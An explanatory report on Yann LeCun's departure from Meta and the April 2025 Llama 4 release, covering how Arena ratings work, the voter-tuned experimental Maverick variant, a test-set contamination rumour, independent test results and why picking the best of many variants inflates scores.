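# Yann LeCun's account of why he left Meta and how Llama 4's benchmark results were manipulated

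## LeCun, Meta's AI groups and how language models are scored

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist who founded Meta's AI research laboratory and later served as the company's chief AI scientist. On 2 January 2026 the *Financial Times* published an interview in which he explained why he was leaving after twelve years. He also discussed Llama 4, the family of AI models Meta had released in April 2025, and said of its published scores, "Results were fudged a little bit." The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes those words directly. It also includes his explanation that the Llama team used different models for different benchmarks, but only in paraphrase.

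Llama is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then tuned to answer and act on requests. A benchmark is a fixed test, scored the same way for every model, used to compare models. So LeCun was talking about the scores outsiders used to judge one of Meta's most important products. The way Meta organized its AI work explains why LeCun, a very senior insider, had not worked on Llama.

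### LeCun's career and his position at Meta

LeCun made his name when most computer scientists thought neural networks impractical. Smith (2025) recounts in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that LeCun proposed an early form of backpropagation in his 1987 doctoral thesis in Paris. Backpropagation traces a network's errors back through its layers and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce those errors. He spent a postdoctoral year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. There he developed convolutional neural networks, which pass the same small pattern detectors over every part of an image, so the network can recognise a stroke or an edge wherever it appears. His version read handwritten digits. NCR put it into cheque-reading machines for banks from the mid-1990s, and at one point it processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States.

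LeCun has taught at New York University since 2003. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award. The introduction to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, likens the award to a Nobel Prize for computer science.

In December 2013 LeCun joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, to found FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory. He had unusual freedom there, and described it to the *Financial Times* as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche", where "money was clearly not going to be a problem" (quoted in Landymore, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*). FAIR's stated mission was "open research for the benefit of all". It opened in California, New York and London, then added Paris in 2015 and several smaller sites later. A researcher who left in 2021 said that "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in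 robotics, vision or speech (Goldman, 2025, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*). Some of this work reached Meta's products, in photo tagging and hate speech detection.

LeCun stepped down as director of the laboratory in 2018 and stayed on as chief AI scientist, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he had, in a way, hated being a director and was not good at managing careers. He said his role over his last seven years at Meta was to advance the science, inspire other people to work on interesting things and contribute to those things himself. Until mid-2025 he reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. So the title of chief AI scientist seems to have given him great prestige and a prominent public voice, but little authority over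 what other teams built.

### FAIR, the GenAI organisation and who built which Llama

FAIR's standing inside Meta began to slip before chatbots became popular. Goldman reports that in 2022 the company folded the laboratory into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and that many researchers left. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Meta looked far behind.

FAIR supplied the first answer in February 2023, when it released Llama. A team of about a dozen people at its Paris office had built the model, according to a November 2025 X post by LeCun that Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025) summarises. The original research paper lists 14 names, which is consistent with his description. More than half of the 14 had left Meta within six months of publication. Goldman cites a report in The Information that many of them left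 after a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Two of those who left went on to found Mistral AI, a French competitor.

Meanwhile Meta had set up a second group, the GenAI organisation, to turn generative AI into products. This group took over Llama, though accounts differ on when. Goldman credits FAIR with both the first Llama and Llama 2, and says a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri took over afterwards. LeCun puts the change one model earlier. He wrote that the GenAI organisation had developed Llama 2, 3 and 4, starting in early 2023, in a post reported in The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, divides the models between the two groups as LeCun does.

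LeCun's version is probably the right one. By November 2025 he had an obvious motive to distance FAIR from Llama, since Llama 4 had disappointed almost everyone, but Llama 2 was a success and he had nothing to gain by crediting another group with it. The disagreement doesn't extend past Llama 2, and all three accounts attribute Llama 4 to the GenAI organisation, which Ahmad Al-Dahle led by then.

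LeCun wrote that he had "not been involved in any Llama", apart from a "very indirect" role in the first and his push for the open release of the second. Landymore, retelling the *Financial Times* interview, writes instead that Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop an LLM and that the later failure came from pressure on "LeCun's unit". This treats two groups as one. Landymore himself quotes LeCun talking about "really cool stuff that they should implement", which distinguishes the "we" who had the ideas from the "they" who built the product.

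In January 2024 Meta brought FAIR and GenAI together in a single larger group, though each kept its own name and work. A former FAIR leader called the change a "blow". Several of the seven former employees who spoke to Goldman in April 2025 said that Meta had since moved resources from exploratory research to products, and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta declined to comment on how it allocates computing power, so that claim rests on their word. LeCun, who still worked there, disputed this gloomy view and told Goldman that having a separate product group let FAIR concentrate on long-term work again. After he left, he was blunter. In the MIT Technology Review interview he called FAIR's research extremely successful, but said that Meta had done less well at turning it into practical technology and products. LeCun founded FAIR, so he is not a neutral judge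 of it, but his complaint matches the former employees' description of research and product groups that had become disconnected.

### Llama 1 to 3 and the appeal of open weights

What made Llama matter outside Meta was less its quality than its availability. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training has set, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models to itself and sold access. Meta released Llama with open weights, meaning that anyone who accepted the licence could download them. (LeCun and Meta usually say "open source".)

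The first Llama came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed only research. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, according to the survey *Evolution of Meta's Llama Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025). A model that small takes little computing power to run or modify, and outsiders quickly did both. Stanford researchers trained the 7-billion version on 52,000 machine-written instructions to make Alpaca, a model that follows requests. Vicuna, another early derivative, was the 13-billion version trained on chat conversations. QLoRA, a technique that compresses the original weights, freezes them and trains only a small add-on, made it possible to adapt even the 65-billion version in about a day on a single graphics processor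 with 48 gigabytes of memory. This meant a university group or a very small company could do serious work on language models.

Meta's leadership debated every week whether Llama 2 should be open, according to LeCun's account in *LLM-pilled*, a French Tech Journal report from a 2026 conference. He said he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed hard for release until Zuckerberg said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, with versions tuned for conversation and a licence that permitted much wider use than research.

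That licence made Llama useful to businesses. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that small start-ups cannot afford to train their own model, and take a strategic risk if they build on one that another company controls. He has an interest in this argument, because he fought for the release and has since founded a company that favours openness. But Goldman, whose article is otherwise unflattering to Meta, also concludes that Llama 2 set off a wave of open development and made Meta a serious contender.

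Llama 3 followed in April 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer calls it Meta's most competitive language model and says adoption grew across the industry. Later releases in the series went up to 405 billion parameters and added versions that accept images. The last was Llama 3.3, in December 2024.

### Tests with right answers

Developers usually publish a table of scores when they announce a new model. Most of the scores come from benchmarks with known right answers. A typical one contains thousands of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. In programming benchmarks, a computer runs the code the model writes to check whether it works.

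Such tests cost little to run, and anyone who has the model can repeat them, but they have well-known weaknesses. The questions are often public, so they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. People also rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that academic tests of this kind have failed to reflect the open-ended ways people now use these systems.

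A table of scores also rests on the unstated assumption that all the scores come from the same model. Near the end of development, a company typically has several variants of a model, each tuned differently and better at some tasks than others. If the company takes the mathematics score from one variant and the conversation score from another, every number in the table can be accurate even though no single model has all those scores.

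### The Arena and its ratings

The other kind of score comes from votes. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena and here the Arena, is a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Because people bring new requests every day, a developer cannot know the questions in advance. But there is no answer key, and visitors vote for the answer they prefer, so a wrong answer can win if it is confident and friendly.

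The Arena uses these votes to rank the models. Ranking them by share of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The site first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and then moved to a related method called the Bradley-Terry model. This method gives each model a strength and assumes that the probability of model A beating model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If A is three times as strong as B, it should win three votes in four. The Arena then calculates the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

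The published Arena score is that strength on a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. For two models whose scores differ by a given gap, the higher-rated one should therefore win this share of the votes, leaving ties aside:

expected win share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The higher-rated model's expected win rate is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.56), or about 0.64, so it should win about 64% of the time. Other gaps work out as follows.

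| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 50 points to every model's score would change nothing. A user would hardly notice a 20-point lead, which means winning about 53 votes in 100, but near the top of a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places. The method also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This works only if the gaps in voters' preferences add up in this way, chains of comparisons connect all the models, and the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of how the model performs.

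### Why companies care about the scores

Singh and colleagues describe the Arena as the de facto standard for comparing generative AI models, with enormous influence on the press, the industry and academic research. They also note that benchmarks in general affect which research people pursue and where funding goes. Several of these researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's in the Arena. Their view of the leaderboard's influence is still easy to accept, because most buyers and journalists cannot test dozens of models themselves and a single ranked list saves them the trouble.

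Singh and colleagues also observe that when developers are choosing among several variants of roughly equal quality, a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one becomes the official release. The leaderboard then starts to shape the models it ranks, and a model can climb by suiting the Arena's voters without getting better at anything else.

Meta had particular reason to want a high ranking. It planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Because it gave away its models' weights, much of the return on a new Llama had to come from the model's reputation and its adoption by developers, who would see its scores first.

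## The Llama 4 release of April 2025 and its disputed scores

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025, an unusual day for a major product launch. Outsiders could download two of its models, Scout and Maverick, while a third, much larger model, Behemoth, was still in training. When someone on Threads, Meta's social network, asked about the timing, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready."

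The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) cites a report in The Information that Meta had repeatedly delayed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations. Those expectations were especially high because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight model that attracted enormous attention. Meta seems to have hurried the release in the end. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), an article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, points to a change in Meta's public code that suggests the company had planned the release for Monday 7 April.

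### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

All three models use a design called mixture of experts, which was new to Llama. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a conventional "dense" model, every token passes through all of the parameters. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. According to Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick alternates dense layers with expert layers. In each expert layer, every token goes to a shared expert and to one of 128 others.

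This is why each model has two parameter counts, active and total. The active parameters, those that process a given token, largely determine how much calculation the model needs. The total determines how much memory it needs, because the computer has to keep every expert loaded.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Experts | Claimed context length | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
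| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | None given | Still in training |

Maverick therefore uses only about 4% of its parameters on any one token, which makes it cheap to run in a data centre but doesn't help someone with a single home computer. Meta said that Scout would fit on one Nvidia H100, an expensive data-centre chip, if the user compressed its parameters to four bits each. Maverick needed a whole server of them. Lambert thought models this large were a poor choice for Llama's audience, because hobbyists and university researchers had adopted small models and Llama 4 had none.

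Meta used Behemoth mainly to help train the other models. It trained Maverick partly to predict the actual next token in its training text and partly to match the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to the possible next tokens. This technique, called distillation, gives the smaller model more information than the actual next token alone. Meta said that Behemoth beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several mathematics and science benchmarks. Outsiders couldn't check this because they couldn't use the model, and Meta later delayed its release.

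Meta's boldest technical claim was that Scout's context length, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 10 million tokens, or roughly fifty long novels. Llama 3's was 128,000. Meta had trained Scout on inputs of only 256,000 tokens, so the claim depended on the model handling inputs about forty times longer than any used in training. Meta's engineers tried to make this possible by leaving information about position out of some of the layers that relate tokens to one another, so that the model would depend less on the positions used in training.

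### The scores Meta published

Meta published a long table of benchmark results for both models. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation despite its title, reproduces the figures alongside those for earlier Llamas. Selected results follow, all as percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 73.4 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
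| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 49.0 | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems from October 2024 to February 2025 | 27.7 | 32.8 | 43.4 |
| MGSM | School mathematics in several languages | 91.6 | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| MMMU | Questions about images | No image input | 69.4 | 73.4 |

The notes on Meta's *Llama 4* page describe a fairly strict testing procedure. Meta gave the models no worked examples before each question and did not score them on the most common of several answers. For GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, where results vary from run to run, it averaged the scores from several runs.

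On these figures, Maverick was a clear advance. It beat the largest Llama 3 model by more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond while using a small fraction of the computation per token. The case for Scout was weaker. Meta called it more powerful than every earlier Llama, but in Meta's own table Scout scored 32.8 on LiveCodeBench, below the older Llama 3.3 70B at 33.3. Scout also scored slightly below both older models on MGSM. These differences are tiny, but they contradict Meta's claim as worded.

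### The 1417 Arena score

Maverick's Arena score attracted the most attention. Meta announced a score of 1417, which put the model in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. This was a remarkable result for a model with open weights.

Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of the GenAI organisation, used the same phrase in his launch post, which Willison reproduces on his blog. Small print on a chart in Meta's materials added that this version was "optimized for conversationality". The Arena listed it as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. In this report, "Experimental Maverick" refers to this variant and "Released Maverick" to the one the public could download.

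Meta disclosed that a special variant had earned the score, but it did not say that this variant was unavailable or how the available one would have scored. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* likewise says that the label "Experimental" was correct, but that nothing told readers the result did not apply to the free download. The omission was worse because Meta cited the 1417 score as evidence that Maverick had the best ratio of performance to cost in its class. A developer would naturally assume that the performance and the cost belonged to the same model.

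People who tried Maverick through various hosting companies found that it behaved quite differently from the model they had used in the Arena, even when they used the instructions Meta recommended. The released version lacked the Arena model's chatty, emoji-filled answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Others then looked through Meta's documentation and found the explanation, which TechCrunch was the first to report.

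Simon Willison, an independent researcher who writes about AI models, told The Verge that the second place had impressed him and that he regretted missing the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me" because he could not use the model that had earned it. Lambert went further and called the results "fake", which is too strong. As far as anyone has shown, real visitors cast the votes and Experimental Maverick won them. The problem was that Meta used its score to advertise a different model. Lambert also thought the stunt had backfired. He found the released model quite smart and reasonable in tone, but thought the variant that was easiest to try had a "juvenile" character and was damaging the reputation of the whole release.

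In a reply that did not address the complaint, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

### The Arena's statement and the published battles

In a statement on 8 April, quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a model customized to appeal to human voters. The Arena promised to change its rules, add Released Maverick to the leaderboard, and publish more than 2,000 of Experimental Maverick's battles, each with the user's request, both answers and the vote.

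In its statement, the Arena did not accuse Meta of breaking a rule. The Verge and heise online both concluded that the Arena's policy at the time did not explicitly forbid customized entries. The Arena also had some reason to be defensive, because it had accepted the entry and displayed the score without adding its own warning.

The battles are public, so anyone can see which answers voters preferred. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that Experimental Maverick consistently wrote longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, compared its answers with those of Released Maverick and wrote that "they aren't close". A reporter who went through the battles for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that users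 kept preferring answers that were wordy and often wrong, though this is one reader's impression, given without a count of errors.

The Arena already had a way to estimate how much such a style is worth. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the research group behind the site, had reported that the ranking changed once it allowed for the length and formatting of answers. The method, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

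log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

Here "style" means measurable features such as an answer's length and its use of headings or lists, each with its own weight w. The calculation estimates the weights and the models' strengths together from all the votes. If long answers tend to win no matter which model writes them, the weight on length is positive, and a model that wins with long answers gets a lower strength than it would without the style adjustment.

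With style control on, Experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. Length and formatting had evidently helped it, but it still ranked high, perhaps because this first version of style control ignored tone. The Arena later added emojis and sentiment to the calculation, using one of Google's Gemini models to classify each response from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones, and Experimental Maverick was one of the models that dropped in rank. The Arena warns that these are only correlations, since a cheerful answer may also be a better one. Still, tuning a model to please voters would produce the same advantages the variant had.

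### What Released Maverick scored

The Arena soon had enough votes to rate Released Maverick. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, with a score of about 1273. It was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

The gap between the two variants was 1417 − 1273, or 144 points. The formula for Arena scores turns this into an expected share of wins:

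expected win share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.437) ≈ 0.70

If voters had directly compared the two Maverick models launched together, they should have preferred the experimental one about 70% of the time, excluding ties.

The 70% is an estimate, because the two scores come from different dates. Arena scores are relative, and the Arena recalculates them as new models arrive and visitors cast more votes. A new entry's score also rests on relatively few votes at first. Scores can drift considerably over longer periods. ApX, a site that collects model ratings, listed Maverick at 1327 in 2026, 54 points above the downloadable version's score in April 2025. The downloadable weights had not changed, so the increase must come from the votes, the competition or the way the Arena calculates its scores. Subtracting 1327 from the old 1417 would give a gap of 90 points and an expected win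 share of only 63%. The two scores from April 2025 were about a week apart, so they should be much more comparable, though a proper comparison would take both from the same day's leaderboard.

The fall to 32nd place also makes Released Maverick look worse than it was. The Decoder pointed out that many of the models' scores differed only slightly. It also noted that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above the widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7, though few programmers would have agreed with that order.

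Zuckerberg used the same example at the end of April, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that Maverick was by then only 35th in the Arena. Zuckerberg answered that Sonnet 3.7 was a great model and wasn't near the top either. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, he said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had "no tuning for that at all".

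This is the clearest account of the episode from anyone at Meta, and it settles the main factual question, because the company's chief executive attributed the gap to tuning for the Arena. He had a fair point that such leaderboards are easy to game. But Meta had treated the ranking as important. It had tried 27 variants privately in the Arena, and three weeks earlier it had put the gamed number in the opening summary of its announcement.

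### The rumour about test questions

A more serious accusation spread the same weekend, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on "test sets", the questions that benchmarks use to measure a model after training. This would have inflated its scores on ordinary benchmarks. The Arena controversy was about a different variant of the model, whose votes were counted honestly.

The allegation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website by someone who claimed to have worked on Llama 4. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* prints a translation. The writer said the model still lagged behind the best open models after repeated training, and that company leaders had suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into the last stage of training to make the results look acceptable. The writer claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name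 off the technical report.

Al-Dahle denied it on 7 April, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the complaints about quality to how the companies hosting the models had set them up. Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, he wrote, so he expected those companies to need several days to get their set-ups right.

The post gave no evidence, and nobody has confirmed who wrote it. Even if it was genuine, it described what leaders had suggested and did not establish what the team did. The writer had also "heard" that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason, which looks doubtful. Meta's head of AI research had just announced her departure, but she ran FAIR, which had not built Llama 4, and Lambert thought her departure was probably unrelated to the model.

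The independent tests gave the rumour some indirect support. *Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout evaluated on all benchmarks!* (2025), by the model-testing company Vals AI, reported that both models excelled on public benchmarks and did poorly on private ones, whose questions a developer cannot see. Maverick came 5th of 27 models on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but 28th of 34 on a tax test and 37th of 54 on contract law. Training on the public questions would produce this pattern.

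Several more innocent causes would also produce uneven results. For example, developers often keep the changes that raise a model's scores on well-known benchmarks, and the model may then be better at science questions than at tax law without having seen any of the answers. Vals AI's own examples are also not entirely consistent. It names MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, as one of the weak spots, and Maverick came last of 32 models there. But the MedQA questions are public, so a team secretly training on test sets could easily have used them, and Maverick's low rank suggests that Meta did not.

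An accidental leak is also possible, since Meta trained Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, including a lot of web text. heise online noted that such accusations recur and are not limited to Meta, and that LeCun himself had complained that many impressive AI results came from memorized material. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta has not disclosed which public datasets it used, so outsiders cannot check how much leakage occurred with Llama 4.

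LiveCodeBench allows a partial check. Meta gave August 2024 as the cutoff for its training data, and the problems behind its published LiveCodeBench score date from October 2024 or later. The main training run could not have included them, but the later tuning, the stage the anonymous post mentioned, could have. Maverick beat Llama 3.1 405B by almost 16 points on these newer problems, so at least some of its improvement was probably real. The deliberate cheating the post described seems unlikely, but some accidental contamination is quite plausible and would hardly be unique to Meta.

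### Were the models badly served?

Al-Dahle's explanation about hosting was partly true. A company that hosts an open model runs the weights on its own machines with its own software, and a mistake in that setup can make a good model give bad answers. Lambert also suspected that hosting problems caused some of the strangest results. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* is an early record of what users could actually get. Two hosts limited Scout to 128,000 tokens and a third to 328,000, far below the advertised 10 million. Meta's own notebook gave a limit of about 1.4 million tokens on a server with eight H100 chips.

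Marking errors also lowered the models' scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, first gave Scout 36 and Maverick 49 on its index, which combines seven benchmarks. It then found that it had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50.

But these problems explain only part of the disappointment. Maverick's score changed by only one point after the correction. It was still 35th in the Arena at the end of April, well after the "several days" that Al-Dahle had asked for. Hosting faults also could not explain the difference between the two Mavericks, which were separate variants that Meta had tuned differently.

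### What independent testers found

Released Maverick performed about as well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as Meta had said. The table compares Meta's main figures with those of Artificial Analysis, as listed in Design for Online's *Meta*, and with a result from Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the progress of AI models.

| Test | Meta's figure | Independent figure |
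|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 80.9 (Artificial Analysis) |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.8 | 67.1 (Artificial Analysis), 67 (Epoch AI) |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.4 | 39.7 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Arena score | 1417 (Experimental Maverick) | About 1273 (Released Maverick) |

Only the Arena score fell sharply. The MMLU-Pro score held up completely. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 2.7-point gap amounts to about five of them, which different prompt wording could easily cause. The LiveCodeBench gap is slightly larger, at 3.7 points, but the benchmark adds new problems over time, so the two figures may come from different sets and don't support a strong conclusion.

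Meta's comparisons with its rivals held up less well. Meta had said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and was comparable to DeepSeek's latest V3 model on reasoning and coding. On the first Artificial Analysis index, GPT-4o scored one point higher than Maverick, and DeepSeek led with 53. Vals AI put Maverick's average accuracy at 67.0%, against 74.7% for DeepSeek V3. But Maverick was more efficient than DeepSeek V3, with less than half as many active parameters, and it could interpret images. The Decoder reported that the Llama 4 models cost up to ten times less to use than GPT-4o.

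Maverick was weak at coding on tests whose results Meta had not chosen to publish. It scored 16% on Aider Polyglot, which tests whether a model can solve programming exercises in several languages by editing code. An OpenAI model released nine days later scored 32%, according to Epoch AI. Maverick and the OpenAI model both scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule.

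The worst results concerned long documents. Meta's announcement relied heavily on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which someone hides a fact in a very long text and asks the model to retrieve it. Lambert observed that passing such a test is necessary for a good long-context model but far from sufficient, because the model may find a sentence without understanding the text around it. Meta's tables also included MTOB, a test in which a model reads a book about Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and then translates to and from it, although Lambert wrote that Meta had released no other evidence. When Meta gave Maverick the whole book instead of half of it, its score for translating into Kalamang fell from 54.0 to 50.8, and its score in the other direction barely changed. Scout's scores fell slightly in both directions. The second half of the book may be less useful, but the models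 clearly got little benefit from the additional text.

Fiction.live, a website for interactive stories, had a harder test, which gives a model a long story and asks questions about it. To answer them, the model must follow changes over time, predict what would logically come next, and distinguish what a character knows from what the reader knows. With stories of about 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, while Maverick scored 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Llama 3.3 70B. For Scout, 120,000 tokens was barely more than 1% of the length that Meta advertised. Hosting faults may have lowered these early results somewhat. Even so, nobody had yet shown that Scout could understand enormous inputs, although Meta had demonstrated that it could accept them and find things in them.

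Epoch AI's overall index, which combines many benchmarks, ranks Maverick 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time of release. That ranking seems fair. The model appears to have been competent and cheap, well ahead of earlier Llamas but not the second-best in the world. Progress since then has been so fast that by December 2026 Maverick ranked 160th of 248.

Artificial Analysis tested the version of Maverick that anyone could download, and it scored within four points of Meta's figure on all three of the main benchmarks. This also limits how much Meta could have gained on those benchmarks by taking each score from a different variant. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that Meta had admitted using specialized, unreleased versions, tuned for particular tasks, to raise its scores in those areas, and LeCun also later spoke of different models for different benchmarks. In the spring of 2025,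 Meta had acknowledged only one such variant, on one leaderboard. If there were others, they either added very little to the three main scores or were used for results that outsiders did not check.

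## How choosing among many versions raises a model's score

Journalists described Llama 4's scores as gamed, manipulated or the product of cheating, and LeCun later called them fudged. These words can cover at least four practices, which raise scores in different ways. The evidence that Meta used them ranges from an anonymous rumour for one practice to a public admission for another.

| Practice | Why the score rises | Evidence for Llama 4 |
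|---|---|---|
| Training on test questions | The model has already seen the answers | An anonymous post, which Meta denied |
| Entering the best of many variants | The company keeps the highest of many scores, and some of that height is luck | Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta variants in the Arena, but nobody has published their scores |
| Using a different variant for each test | Every test gets the variant that suits it | Certain for the Arena, unproven for the other benchmarks |
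| Tuning a variant to a test's judges | The model learns what voters reward | Meta disclosed that it had optimized the variant for conversation, and Zuckerberg later confirmed the tuning |

A company can easily combine these practices. It can tune twenty variants to please voters, keep the one with the highest score, and use it only on the leaderboard. Meta probably did something close to this. Unlike training on test questions, the other three practices produce genuine scores but mislead people about which model produced them or how many attempts it took.

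### Counting Meta's private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the April 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, grew out of a complaint from Cohere. The company had entered its Aya Expanse model in the Arena in 2024, and its researchers noticed that the Arena seemed to show it to visitors much less often than it showed rival models. They asked the operators about this in November and learned during those conversations that some companies were privately testing several variants of their models.

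The researchers' battle records and leaderboard snapshots cover about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. But the Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers had to find the hidden models another way. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. The script asked both anonymous models "Who are you?", then a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the survey should not have affected the rankings.

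Singh and colleagues attributed 27 of the hidden models to Meta, with codenames such as "goose", "gaia" and "unicorn-engine-4". In a smaller survey of the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, they found another 16, for a total of 43. On the main leaderboard, Google had 10 private models, Amazon had 7, xAI and the start-up Reka had one each, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. They date all 27 of Meta's variants to March, the month before Llama 4 came out, although their daily counts include battles involving "frost" and "anonymous-engine-2" in February.

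Asking a model who made it is unreliable. Five experimental systems from the Arena's own operators identified themselves as ChatGPT, and another company's model built on Llama might well name Meta. Fourteen more hidden models gave no usable answer. The timing also made Meta stand out, and Singh and colleagues concede that they may have undercounted companies with fewer launches in those months. The figure of 27 is still probably about right, because the operators know exactly who entered what and did not dispute it when they published a list of the paper's errors.

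Willison already knew that the Arena previewed unreleased models, but he wrote that the scale of the testing surprised him. Google may also have been testing several unreleased models there for some time. One of its experimental Gemini models took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and a different experimental Gemini regained first place a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google must have had several ready.

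### Why the best of several scores is too high

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If a company enters the same model twice, the two copies will face different opponents, questions and voters, and get slightly different scores. If the company reports only the higher score, that score partly reflects luck as well as the model's ability.

Dice show the same effect. A single die averages 3.5. If you roll two and keep the higher number, the average is about 4.5, though the dice are the same.

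Singh and colleagues prove that this happens with any scores that vary by chance. Let F(x) be the probability that one variant scores x or less. The best of N equally good variants scores x or less only if all N of them do, which has probability F(x)^N when their errors are independent. The average gain from keeping the best is then

expected best score − expected single score = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)^N] dx

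F(x) is a probability. When it is strictly between 0 and 1, multiplying it by itself makes it smaller, so the expression in the brackets is positive. The gain disappears only if there is one variant or if the scores don't vary by chance.

The gain depends on the number of variants and on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 10 points after about 1,200. The next table assumes a standard error of 10 points and normally distributed errors.

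| Equal variants tested | Average gain from keeping the best | Gain by the paper's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 26 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 25 points | 30 points |

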